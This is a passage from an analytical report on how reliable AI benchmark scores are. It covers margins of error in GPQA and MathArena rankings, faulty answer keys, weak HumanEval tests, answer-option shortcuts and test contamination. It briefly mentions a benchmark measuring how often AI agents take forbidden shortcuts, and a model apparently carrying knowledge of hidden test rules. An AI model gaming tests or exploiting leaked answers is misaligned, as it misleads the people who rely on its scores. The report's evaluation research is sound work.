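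Pairing reduces the standard error in this example from 2.3 points to 1.3, but the usual formula is unreliable with so few disagreements. Dividing the 1.5-point gap by 1.3 and treating the result as normally distributed gives a probability of about 0.26, which makes the evidence look stronger than the exact probability of 0.45 does.

By the same calculation, a 5 to 0 split in the disagreements has a probability of 0.06, and a 6 to 0 split has a probability of 0.03. With one run each, a model therefore needs a lead of at least six questions to pass the conventional threshold of 0.05, and more if the other model wins any disagreements. Six questions are 3.0 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, 3.7 on HumanEval and 20 on one year's AIME. If a model solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems, no other model could show a convincing lead over it, because even a perfect score would be only five problems higher.

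A paired test needs results for each question, but most public rankings give only totals. MathArena is an exception because Balunovic and colleagues released the models' answers, and a Stanford collection of MathArena data now covers 1,734 items. A single margin of error for each model cannot replace per-question results, because the variation in the difference between two models' scores depends on the pair.

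### The GPQA ranking of September 2026

Vals AI's final GPQA Diamond list shows how these limits affect a real ranking. The number of correct answers in the table is the accuracy multiplied by 198, the number of questions in the test. Some of these counts end in .5, which suggests that each score is an average of two runs of the test.

| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Questions right | Price per million output tokens |
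|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | 189 | $12 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.20% | 188.5 | $20 |
| 3 | Grok 4.6 | 94.70% | 187.5 | $6 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.44% | 187 | $3.75 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93.94% | 186 | $7.50 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.43% | 185 | $50 |
| 17 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.42% | 183 | $3.96 |

The top 17 models, from eight companies, score within about six questions of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks five places above Claude Fable 5.1, which costs more than 13 times as much per output token, but the two-question difference between them is too small to justify choosing one over the other.

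Even the difference between first and 17th place is doubtful. Wang found that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of a single model's score, which here is between 1.5 and 1.9 points. The 3.0-point gap is at most about two standard errors. It is also the largest of the 136 gaps between pairs of these 17 models, and the largest of many gaps will often look impressive by chance. Averaging two passes makes the scores somewhat more reliable than one pass, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much without the results for each question.

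The list does separate models whose scores are further apart. OpenAI's o1, at 73.2%, is 22 points below the leader, which is more than six standard errors even without pairing the results by question.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks using a saturation index, which measures how close the leading models' scores are. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that the top models are harder to tell apart. The calculation for Vals AI's GPQA list goes as follows.

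1. Subtract the fifth-highest score from the highest. The gap is 0.9545 − 0.9394 = 0.0152.
2. Replace the number of questions n with an "effective" number, n^α. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 by default, which turns 198 questions into about 14.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap from the two scores and the effective number of questions, without pairing. It is 0.084, or 8.4 points.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error to get R = 0.18.
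5. Calculate the index, S = exp(−R²), which is 0.97.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when the index is at least 0.9, "high" from 0.7 and "moderate" from 0.3. GPQA Diamond's saturation is therefore very high. But if α is 1, so that all 198 questions count, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, R rises to 0.67 and the index drops to 0.64, so the same scores give only moderate saturation.

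The default setting is a compromise, because the 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand questions and Akhtar and colleagues did not want the largest to look unsaturated just because of their size. However, nothing about GPQA's questions suggests that 198 of them should be treated as only 14, and doing so makes the standard error almost four times as large.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left the benchmarks in largely the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. Using the top three models instead of the top five also gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. Most of the changes were to a neighbouring label, whereas GPQA in this example skips one. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular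 one is saturated.

The labels are also easy to misread, because a test with "moderate" saturation may be unable to rank the leading models. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for telling two models apart, corresponds to an index of only 0.02. Both values for GPQA, 0.97 and 0.64, are far above that, so the top five models are statistically indistinguishable under both settings.

The index also does not measure how close the models are to the ceiling. If the top five models on a test of 198 questions scored between 48.5% and 50%, the index would be 0.99 at the default setting, higher than for GPQA. By the definitions of Akhtar and colleagues, that test would be stagnant rather than saturated. A reader needs the scores as well as the index to tell the two apart.

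### MathArena's rank intervals

Balunovic and colleagues give each model a range of possible ranks. They compare every pair of models with a paired permutation test, which swaps the two models' results on each pair of answers to the same problem with a probability of one half. They repeat this many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that did significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that did significantly worse.

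The table shows the results for three competitions from 2025. A model "could be first" if no other model did significantly better.

| Competition | Problems | Models tested | Highest score | Models that could be first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 51 | 95.0% | 9 |
| BRUMO (Brown University) | 30 | 32 | 95.8% | 9 |
| CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon University) | 40 | 22 | 90.0% | 4 |

GPT-5 had the highest AIME score, but its rank could be anywhere from 1 to 9. GPT OSS 120B, which scored five points lower, could also be first. The ranks of GPT-4o (50th) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (51st) had no such uncertainty, because their scores of 11.7% and 3.3% were far below the rest and clearly different from each other.

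CMIMC, a harder test, separated the leaders better, as expected. Its ten extra problems and smaller number of models may partly explain this. When Balunovic and colleagues combined these three competitions with HMMT, 130 problems in total, GPT-5's range of possible ranks narrowed to between 1 and 4, but four models could still be first.

Balunovic and colleagues conclude that their competitions can reliably distinguish most models. That is fair for the full list, where AIME scores run from 3% to 95%, but less so for the leaders. The ranges may also be too narrow, because the permutation test appears to treat the four answers to each problem as independent pairs. *Beyond Benchmarks* is more cautious about MathArena's proof contests, which have 6 to 12 problems each, and uses them only to track the field's progress, not to compare individual models.

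## Wrong answer keys, weak tests and answer-option shortcuts

Margins of error don't account for grading mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, the best models miss so few questions that a few wrong answers in the key would affect the top scores as much as chance does. Weak unit tests and answer options that hint at the correct choice can raise a score even if the model was never trained on the benchmark.

### How wrong keys lower the ceiling

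Suppose a fraction e of a test's questions have a wrong key. A model answers a fraction a of the sound questions correctly, and its answers match the key on a fraction m of the faulty ones. Its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

An ideal solver gets every sound question right (a = 1) and never matches a wrong key (m = 0), so it scores 1 − e, where e is the share of keys that are wrong. If 5% of the keys are wrong, it scores 95%. A model that scores 97% on the same test must have matched at least two-fifths of the wrong keys.

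Wrong answer keys may not change the ranking of models. If 5% of the keys are wrong and no model matches them, all scores shrink by the same factor, and a 5-point gap becomes 4.75 points. The order changes only if some models match the wrong keys more often than others. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the keys of 612 questions without showing it the twelve tested models' answers. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that two tied models ended up 0.3 points apart.

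The auditor in that study was a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the models it was helping to grade. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The audit upheld the objection to the key for 59 of these questions. Agreement among models is therefore a useful sign that a key is wrong, but it is far from proof.

### How many GPQA Diamond questions are faulty

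In an NYU blog post, one of GPQA's creators expected up to about a third of all the questions collected to contain mistakes, and estimated that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound. Diamond's selection rule removes many bad questions, but an expert can still agree with the question writer for the wrong reason. The creator guesses that this is rare but offers no measurement.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 20 experts, 17 with PhDs in relevant fields, to check a worked solution for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt. However, GPT-4 had drafted the worked solutions from the question writers' explanations, so the experts were checking an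 argument for the official answer and may have accepted some answers that they would not have reached themselves.

Statistics can also help identify suspect questions. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on any sound question too, so a question on which they do worse is worth checking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses correlations between questions to choose fifty for expert review. In one case, the expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed. Some of their answer keys treated percentage growth as adding the same amount each year.

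*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a related method to 165 GPQA Diamond questions and flags six. On these, weaker models answer almost at random, while stronger models converge on an option that the key marks as wrong. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but the paper treats the keys as correct and suggests that the wrong options are convincing, as GPQA's writers intended. It also assumes that a question could enter Diamond only if both expert validators answered it correctly, which is stricter than the actual rule.

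If seven answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.5%. The best independent score by October 2026 was 96.3%, or about seven misses, so the top models may already be at the ceiling. Checking whether they miss the same seven questions that the experts doubted would require results for each question.

A higher error rate is harder to reconcile with that score. Suppose 8% of the questions, about 16 of the 198, were faulty. Even if the model answered all 182 sound questions correctly, it would have to match the key on at least nine of the 16 faulty ones, which could happen in several ways.

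The questions might be ambiguous, with a defensible key that is not the only good answer. If each of the 16 had two equally good options and the model chose between them at random, the probability of it matching the key at least nine times would be about 0.40. If the right answer were missing and the model guessed among all four options, that probability would be below 0.01. An 8% rate is therefore plausible only if most of the "faulty" questions are ambiguous, or if the model has some other way to find the key's answer.

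A model can sometimes answer a flawed question correctly by working out what the question writer meant. In a post, GPQA's creator describes a quantum physics question that wrongly refers to the Kraus operators of a state, when only a channel (a process that changes states) has them. One expert validator pointed out the error. A physicist who later contacted the creator could still identify the intended answer, because only one option satisfied the necessary mathematical conditions. The creator argues that once models pass the ceiling, further gains will mostly come from predicting question writers' mistakes.

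A model may also have seen the answer key in training. It could then reproduce a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so a high score on faulty questions would be a warning sign of memorisation. But a model that infers what the question writer intended gives the same answers, and we can't tell from a total score which of the two happened.

The simplest explanation is that fewer than 16 keys are wrong. The expert review supports this explanation, which requires no special ability or leaked answers. However, experts who review a difficult test can miss many errors, as happened with FrontierMath.

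### Error rates in harder tests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before release, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but wanted humans to check them before it released new scores.

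The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log shows that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of the original 350.

| Part of the test | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share of original problems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
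| Tier 4 (hardest) | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |

The earlier estimate of 5% was far too low, although some of the corrections in June may have been minor. FrontierMath answers are numbers or mathematical expressions, so a good solver will rarely match a wrong key by chance. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, an ideal solver could have scored only about 67% on the old version. On such a test, the best models can appear to have plenty of room to improve when they are already close to the highest achievable score.

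Outside researchers found similar problems in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Decoder notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

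Scale AI, which helped create HLE, then ran its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%, or 25% when it counted expert disagreement differently. These figures differ from 29% partly because auditors vary in how much disagreement they require before calling an answer wrong. Even the lowest figure is five times the rate experts found in GPQA Diamond.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. The last two columns of the table cover only questions where they changed the problem or the answer.

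| Model | Full test, original | Full test, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The corrections changed the gaps between models on the full test but not their ranking. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, because GPT-5.2 gained more from the corrections and scored highest on the changed questions. The models matched the original key on 8% to 20% of those questions, so m in the formula above was greater than zero and differed between models.

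Some of the original keys were arguable rather than plainly wrong. One question was about a way to speed up text generation in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the rate theory predicts.

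The revised scores may be slightly too high. Frontier models helped to check the answers and suggest fixes, so the new keys could favour answers that such models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### HumanEval's weak unit tests

A wrong key usually lowers a good solver's score, while a weak unit test inflates scores by accepting wrong programs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found many such programs on HumanEval. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. Its program passed every original test even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that does not keep them in order.

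To catch such mistakes, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus. It gives ChatGPT a correct solution and prompts it for about 30 inputs likely to expose errors. It then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. It runs both the model's program and the correct solution on each input and compares the results. For about half of the problems, Liu and colleagues also wrote rules to exclude inputs that the task does not allow.

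The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original. The table shows scores for one deterministic answer per problem. The last column is the difference in score multiplied by 164, the number of problems in HumanEval.

| Model | Original tests | Expanded tests | Wrong programs the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
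| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests was wrong. Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models, by up to 23% of their original value. A few of the failures may reflect vague task descriptions, since a program can reasonably handle unusual inputs differently from the reference solution.

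Liu and colleagues emphasise that WizardCoder and Phind, two openly available models, overtook ChatGPT on the expanded tests. This evidence is weaker, because WizardCoder leads by only two problems and Phind by six, and gaps that small could easily be chance. The result also depends on how the models produce their answers. With random sampling, Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests (71.6% to 69.4%), and WizardCoder was still well behind ChatGPT on the expanded tests (54.5% to 62.5%).

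The quality of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues made a smaller version of their test set, with about 16 tests per problem, chosen largely because they had caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its 76.2% on the full set.

They also found faults in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, but missing brackets made it reject 31 December 1999. These faults had little direct effect on scores, because HumanEval grades most programs against fixed expected outputs. However, none of the original tests exposed the date error, which shows how little they covered.

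These results suggest that the highest HumanEval scores may overstate how many programs are correct. For example, o4-mini's score of 99.3% in 2025 is the share of its programs that passed the unit tests.

### Choosing an answer without the question

A model can gain marks on a multiple-choice test by noticing which option looks right. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a test had no separate training questions, they trained the model on one half of the test and evaluated it on the other.

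On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the model scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing earns only 10%, but the model scored 41%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and they may differ in style from the correct ones. SuperGPQA, an attempt to expand GPQA with the help of language models, has a similar weakness, with the model scoring 34% compared with 10% for guessing. GPQA itself was explicitly designed to avoid cues in its answer options.

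These results show how much information the options contain, not how much of it models normally use. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 commonsense questions chosen to reveal reliance on such shortcuts, and found that the models did not rely on them when they could see both the question and the options. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that shortcuts alone do not explain high rankings on multiple-choice tests.

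A model can also use some of the knowledge a question is meant to test to work out the answer from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can only because it is the one drink, or it might use what it knows about recycling to infer that the question is about that and choose the can for that reason.

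Newer models can be much better at choosing the right answer from the options alone, so a test that one model cannot solve this way may be solvable by the next. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on 400 legal questions that had passed a screening for options that give away the answer. With the questions hidden, GPT-5.6 still chose correctly 52.4% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, no better than chance. Both models reason before they answer, so longer reasoning does not explain the difference. Making Anthropic's Sonnet reason at length raised its score only from 34.3% to 38.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

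### Answering without the options

The reverse experiment shows the question without the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared multiple-choice and free-answer formats using 27 models and 15 tests. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to a model's performance if the model finished reasoning before it saw the options. Large models that could see the options while reasoning, as they can in standard GPQA tests, tended to score significantly higher than they did with free answers.

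Chandak and colleagues had language models answer GPQA Diamond questions without seeing the answer options. Many of the questions make sense only with their options, so the researchers used 126 that two human graders considered specific enough to have one correct answer. Another language model compared each response with the official answer. Scores fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best model, from 2025 or earlier, scored 60%.

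Guessing explains part of the fall. If a model can work out 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores 70%. The remaining difference probably comes from ruling out options and using them to check a calculation.

The ranking also changed, with Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM falling sharply and several GPT models rising. With only 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so small changes in rank are weak evidence of a real difference between models, but Chandak and colleagues report that some changes are statistically significant.

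Free-form answers are useful only if the grading is reliable. Chandak and colleagues tested grading methods on MATH, a set of competition problems that a program can grade. They measured how well each method agreed with the true results, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A small language model with access to the official answer reached 0.97. A multiple-choice version of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it could not solve without the options. On GPQA Diamond, the best automatic graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

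Hiding the options could also help explain how models match the key on GPQA's faulty questions. Chandak and colleagues noticed that a model typically tries again or considers each option in turn when its own answer is not among the options. On a faulty question, this could lead the model to the answer the question writer intended, even if it had never seen the key. Without the options, such a model would probably give its own answer, whereas a model that had memorised the key could still give the writer's.

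## How test questions enter training and raise scores

Most of the ways that test answers can reach a model involve its training data, from which it can memorise them. Developers can also fit a model to a test by choosing between versions by their scores, and a model with a search tool can look up answers during the test.

### Copies on the web and in code repositories

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text gathered from websites and code repositories. People post contest problems with solutions there, and researchers publish whole benchmarks as files so that others can run them. Developers often look for overlaps by searching the training text for strings of words from the test. Bordt and colleagues note that Meta, in its report on Llama 3, used this method and estimated that overlaps raised scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag,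 two multiple-choice tests of common sense.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a more extreme case. The researchers gave pretrained models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the test's next questions in their official order, with the correct answers. In all, it reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K (school mathematics), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science) and nearly all of HumanEval.

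A model could not learn which problem comes next in the test from a web page about one problem, so the training data probably contained the test files themselves. The experiment does not show whether a web crawler collected them or somebody added them. Copying on this scale is avoidable, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and none of OpenBookQA under the same conditions.

### Paraphrases, translations and synthetic data

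A search for shared strings misses reworded or translated questions. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which such copies still raised test scores. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts reworded copies as contamination, but describes a debate about whether they should count, since it is hard to tell whether a model recalls the answer or works it out.

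Developers also train models, known as students, on text written by another model, known as the teacher. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which a teacher that had overfitted to a test contaminated its students, even though the data used to teach them was clean. Searching that data for test questions would not have revealed the problem.

Synthetic training data sometimes contains visible test material. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites an analysis that found small amounts of benchmark-specific data in Alpaca and Vicuna, two public training sets that consist largely of replies from OpenAI's models.

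### Problem sets for reinforcement learning

Old contest papers are an obvious source of problems for reinforcement learning. If the training problems include the 2024 AIME, the model is rewarded for answering that test's questions correctly. Some developers check for such overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from a dozen groups of tests, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, to find shared strings, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

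The closest documented case of a leak at this stage involves Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, and Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks graded by hidden tests. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, R40 Research found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task's files contradicted such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the old rule.

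A replication with one attempt per task found likely cases on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and on 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Neither investigation shows how the rules reached the model, so reinforcement learning is only one possible explanation.

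### Repeated tuning against the same test

A test can shape a model even if none of its questions enter the training data, because developers train many versions of a model and keep those that score well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data through extensive trials scored on benchmarks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents take forbidden shortcuts, treats repeated use of one test as leakage through the evaluator rather than through the data.

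If twenty versions of a model are equally good, and chance moves each version's score independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be on average 3.7 points above their true level. Repeating the test removes the gain from luck in a single run, but not the gain from a version happening to suit these particular questions.

### Web search during the test

A model that can search the web during a test may find the questions and their answers online. Han and colleagues called this "search-time data contamination" in a 2025 paper. Cleaning the training data does not prevent it, but testers can turn off search or block the pages that hold the answers.

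GPQA's "Google-proof" design offers little protection against test questions entering training. The non-experts who tried the questions searched the web before the questions were published, so their low score does not show what a model could find now.

### Practising the task without the test questions

A developer can also train a model on questions similar to a test's without using the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They do not consider it malpractice, because preparing a model for the tasks it will face is a normal aim of training. But it confounds comparisons, because if two models are otherwise equally capable and only one has practised the format, that one will score higher.

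To measure the effect, they tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. With the same pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then trained every model further on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this practice, and the newer models no longer had a significant lead.

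Leaked questions could also have produced the original lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These tests usually check which answer the model finds the most likely continuation of the question, and in that format newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Both formats used the same questions, so memory of them is unlikely to explain the lead. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead there.

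Equal practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average and by as many as 21.

These results show where the newer models' lead came from, but the lead may still partly reflect real ability. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics, and a model that learned it in pretraining can do more than one that did not. There is a stronger case for discounting the lead on MMLU, because that test is meant to measure knowledge, not skill at choosing between lettered options.

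Heavy practice on one test's style may not help when the tasks change slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions of those tasks that have different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so these falls probably overstate how closely the models had fitted the originals.

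### A simple model of inflated scores

Suppose a share c of a test's items is contaminated. The model would answer a share p of all items correctly through ability alone, and memory lets it answer a share m of the contaminated items correctly. Its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-c)\,p + c\,m$$

Without contamination the score would be p. Subtracting p leaves the inflation:

$$\text{inflation} = c\,(m-p)$$

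If 30% of a test's items are contaminated, a model with accuracy p = 0.60 on clean items and m = 0.95 on contaminated ones scores 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 70.5%, which is 10.5 points higher than it would score without contamination. A stronger model with p = 0.94 and m = 1 scores 95.8%, a gain of only 1.8 points, because it would have solved most of the contaminated items anyway.

When scores are near the ceiling, a gain of 1.8 points from contamination in one leading model could change the ranking. In Vals AI's final GPQA Diamond list, the first model leads the fifth by only 1.5 points.

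If two models have the same c and m, the term cm cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{gap} = (1-c)\,(p_1-p_2)$$

If 30% of a test's questions have leaked and two models always answer those correctly, a true gap of 10 points between the models shrinks to 7. The leaked questions also add no random variation, so the test separates the models about as well as a clean test with 70% as many questions. For GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, that would be about 139.

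Esposito and Zhang use the same factor in their economic model, where an item's power to separate language models falls in proportion to its exposure. They assume this relationship, whereas here it follows from the arithmetic.

The formula for the inflation assumes that the leaked items are as hard for the model as the rest, and that seeing them does not help with other items. The formula for the gap also assumes that the leak affects both models equally, and any of these assumptions can be false.

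Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, simulate tests in which 30% of the items are contaminated, chosen either at random or by difficulty. Contaminating easy items barely changes the score, but contaminating hard ones turns many wrong answers into right ones.

In the formula, p must then be the model's unaided accuracy on the leaked items, not on the whole test. For the model with p = 0.60 and m = 0.95, the inflation would be 1.5 points if its unaided accuracy on the leaked items were 90%, and 19.5 points if it were 30%. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy items leak more often because specialists' hard questions circulate less widely, but they give no measurements.

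The same arithmetic helps with attempts to subtract contamination from a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks as wrong every question that a model reproduced, which lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. This subtracts all of cm, as if the model could not have solved any of those questions unaided.

ERNIE did not reproduce 19.9% of the test questions. These account for the remaining 17.2 points of its score, so it answered about 86% of them correctly, compared with about 92% of the questions it reproduced. Using 0.86 for p and 0.92 for m gives an estimated inflation of about 5 points, not 74. The true figure may be higher, because the model could have seen questions that it did not reproduce.

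### Inserting multiple-choice questions on purpose

Nobody knows what a commercial model would have scored if the test questions had not leaked into its training text. Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by training models with and without the test questions. The table shows the accuracies that Bordt and colleagues measured on questions from seven multiple-choice tests, after keeping some of the questions out of the training text.

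| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised scores by 6 points for the smallest model and by more than 15 for the two largest. This takes very little text, since one copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data.

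These results show that contamination can widen the gap between models as well as shrink it. The largest model led the smallest by 9.8 points on questions that were not in the training data and by 19.5 points on questions that appeared there four times, because the larger model memorised more of them. With 144 copies of each question, both models memorised nearly everything and the lead disappeared, as the formula predicts when every item is contaminated and m is the same for both models.

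*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, includes models trained on 100 billion tokens with test questions inserted a known number of times. A single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. The models mostly did no better on unseen questions from the same tests, which supports the assumption that a leaked question does not help a model answer others.

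But contamination can also lower a score. On WinoGrande, which asks who or what a word in a sentence refers to, the *Hubble* models did worse on slightly altered versions of leaked questions than on unseen ones. When the researchers inserted questions in multiple-choice form and then tested the models on fill-in-the-blank versions, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. In such cases m is smaller than p.

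### Inserting problems with written answers

A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question, but it can make an error at any token of a written solution. If it continues a memorised solution correctly with probability 0.99 at each token, it completes 400 tokens without an error only 2% of the time, compared with 67% at a probability of 0.999.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored close to uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. But in the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, four copies were enough to raise the scores of similarly sized models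 on multiple-choice questions by 6 to 11 points.

The gains came entirely from memory, because scores fell back to practically zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, regardless of the number of copies. Random sampling also weakened the effect. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about 2 in lightly contaminated ones.

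Frontier models may need fewer copies to benefit. The models in this experiment could not do the mathematics, so they had to reproduce a whole solution. A model that can already reason might only need to remember the final answer, which it could use to choose between two lines of working.

A few copies of test questions leaked into fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, can be enough to raise the scores of larger models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, and the other on 15,000 clean examples.

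The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher on average than the comparison model. It scored 40.0% on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME, while the comparison model scored 29.2% and 21.7%, respectively. The reported averages imply that it scored about 59% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 42% for the other model. Both models scored 77.5% on AMC 2023, an easier contest.

Even with every AIME problem in its training data three times, the model failed more than half of them, so m was only 0.40. Leaking the problems was an easy way to raise the score, but fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples was more effective, giving scores of 60.0% and 62.5% on the two AIME years.

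### How later training erases the gain

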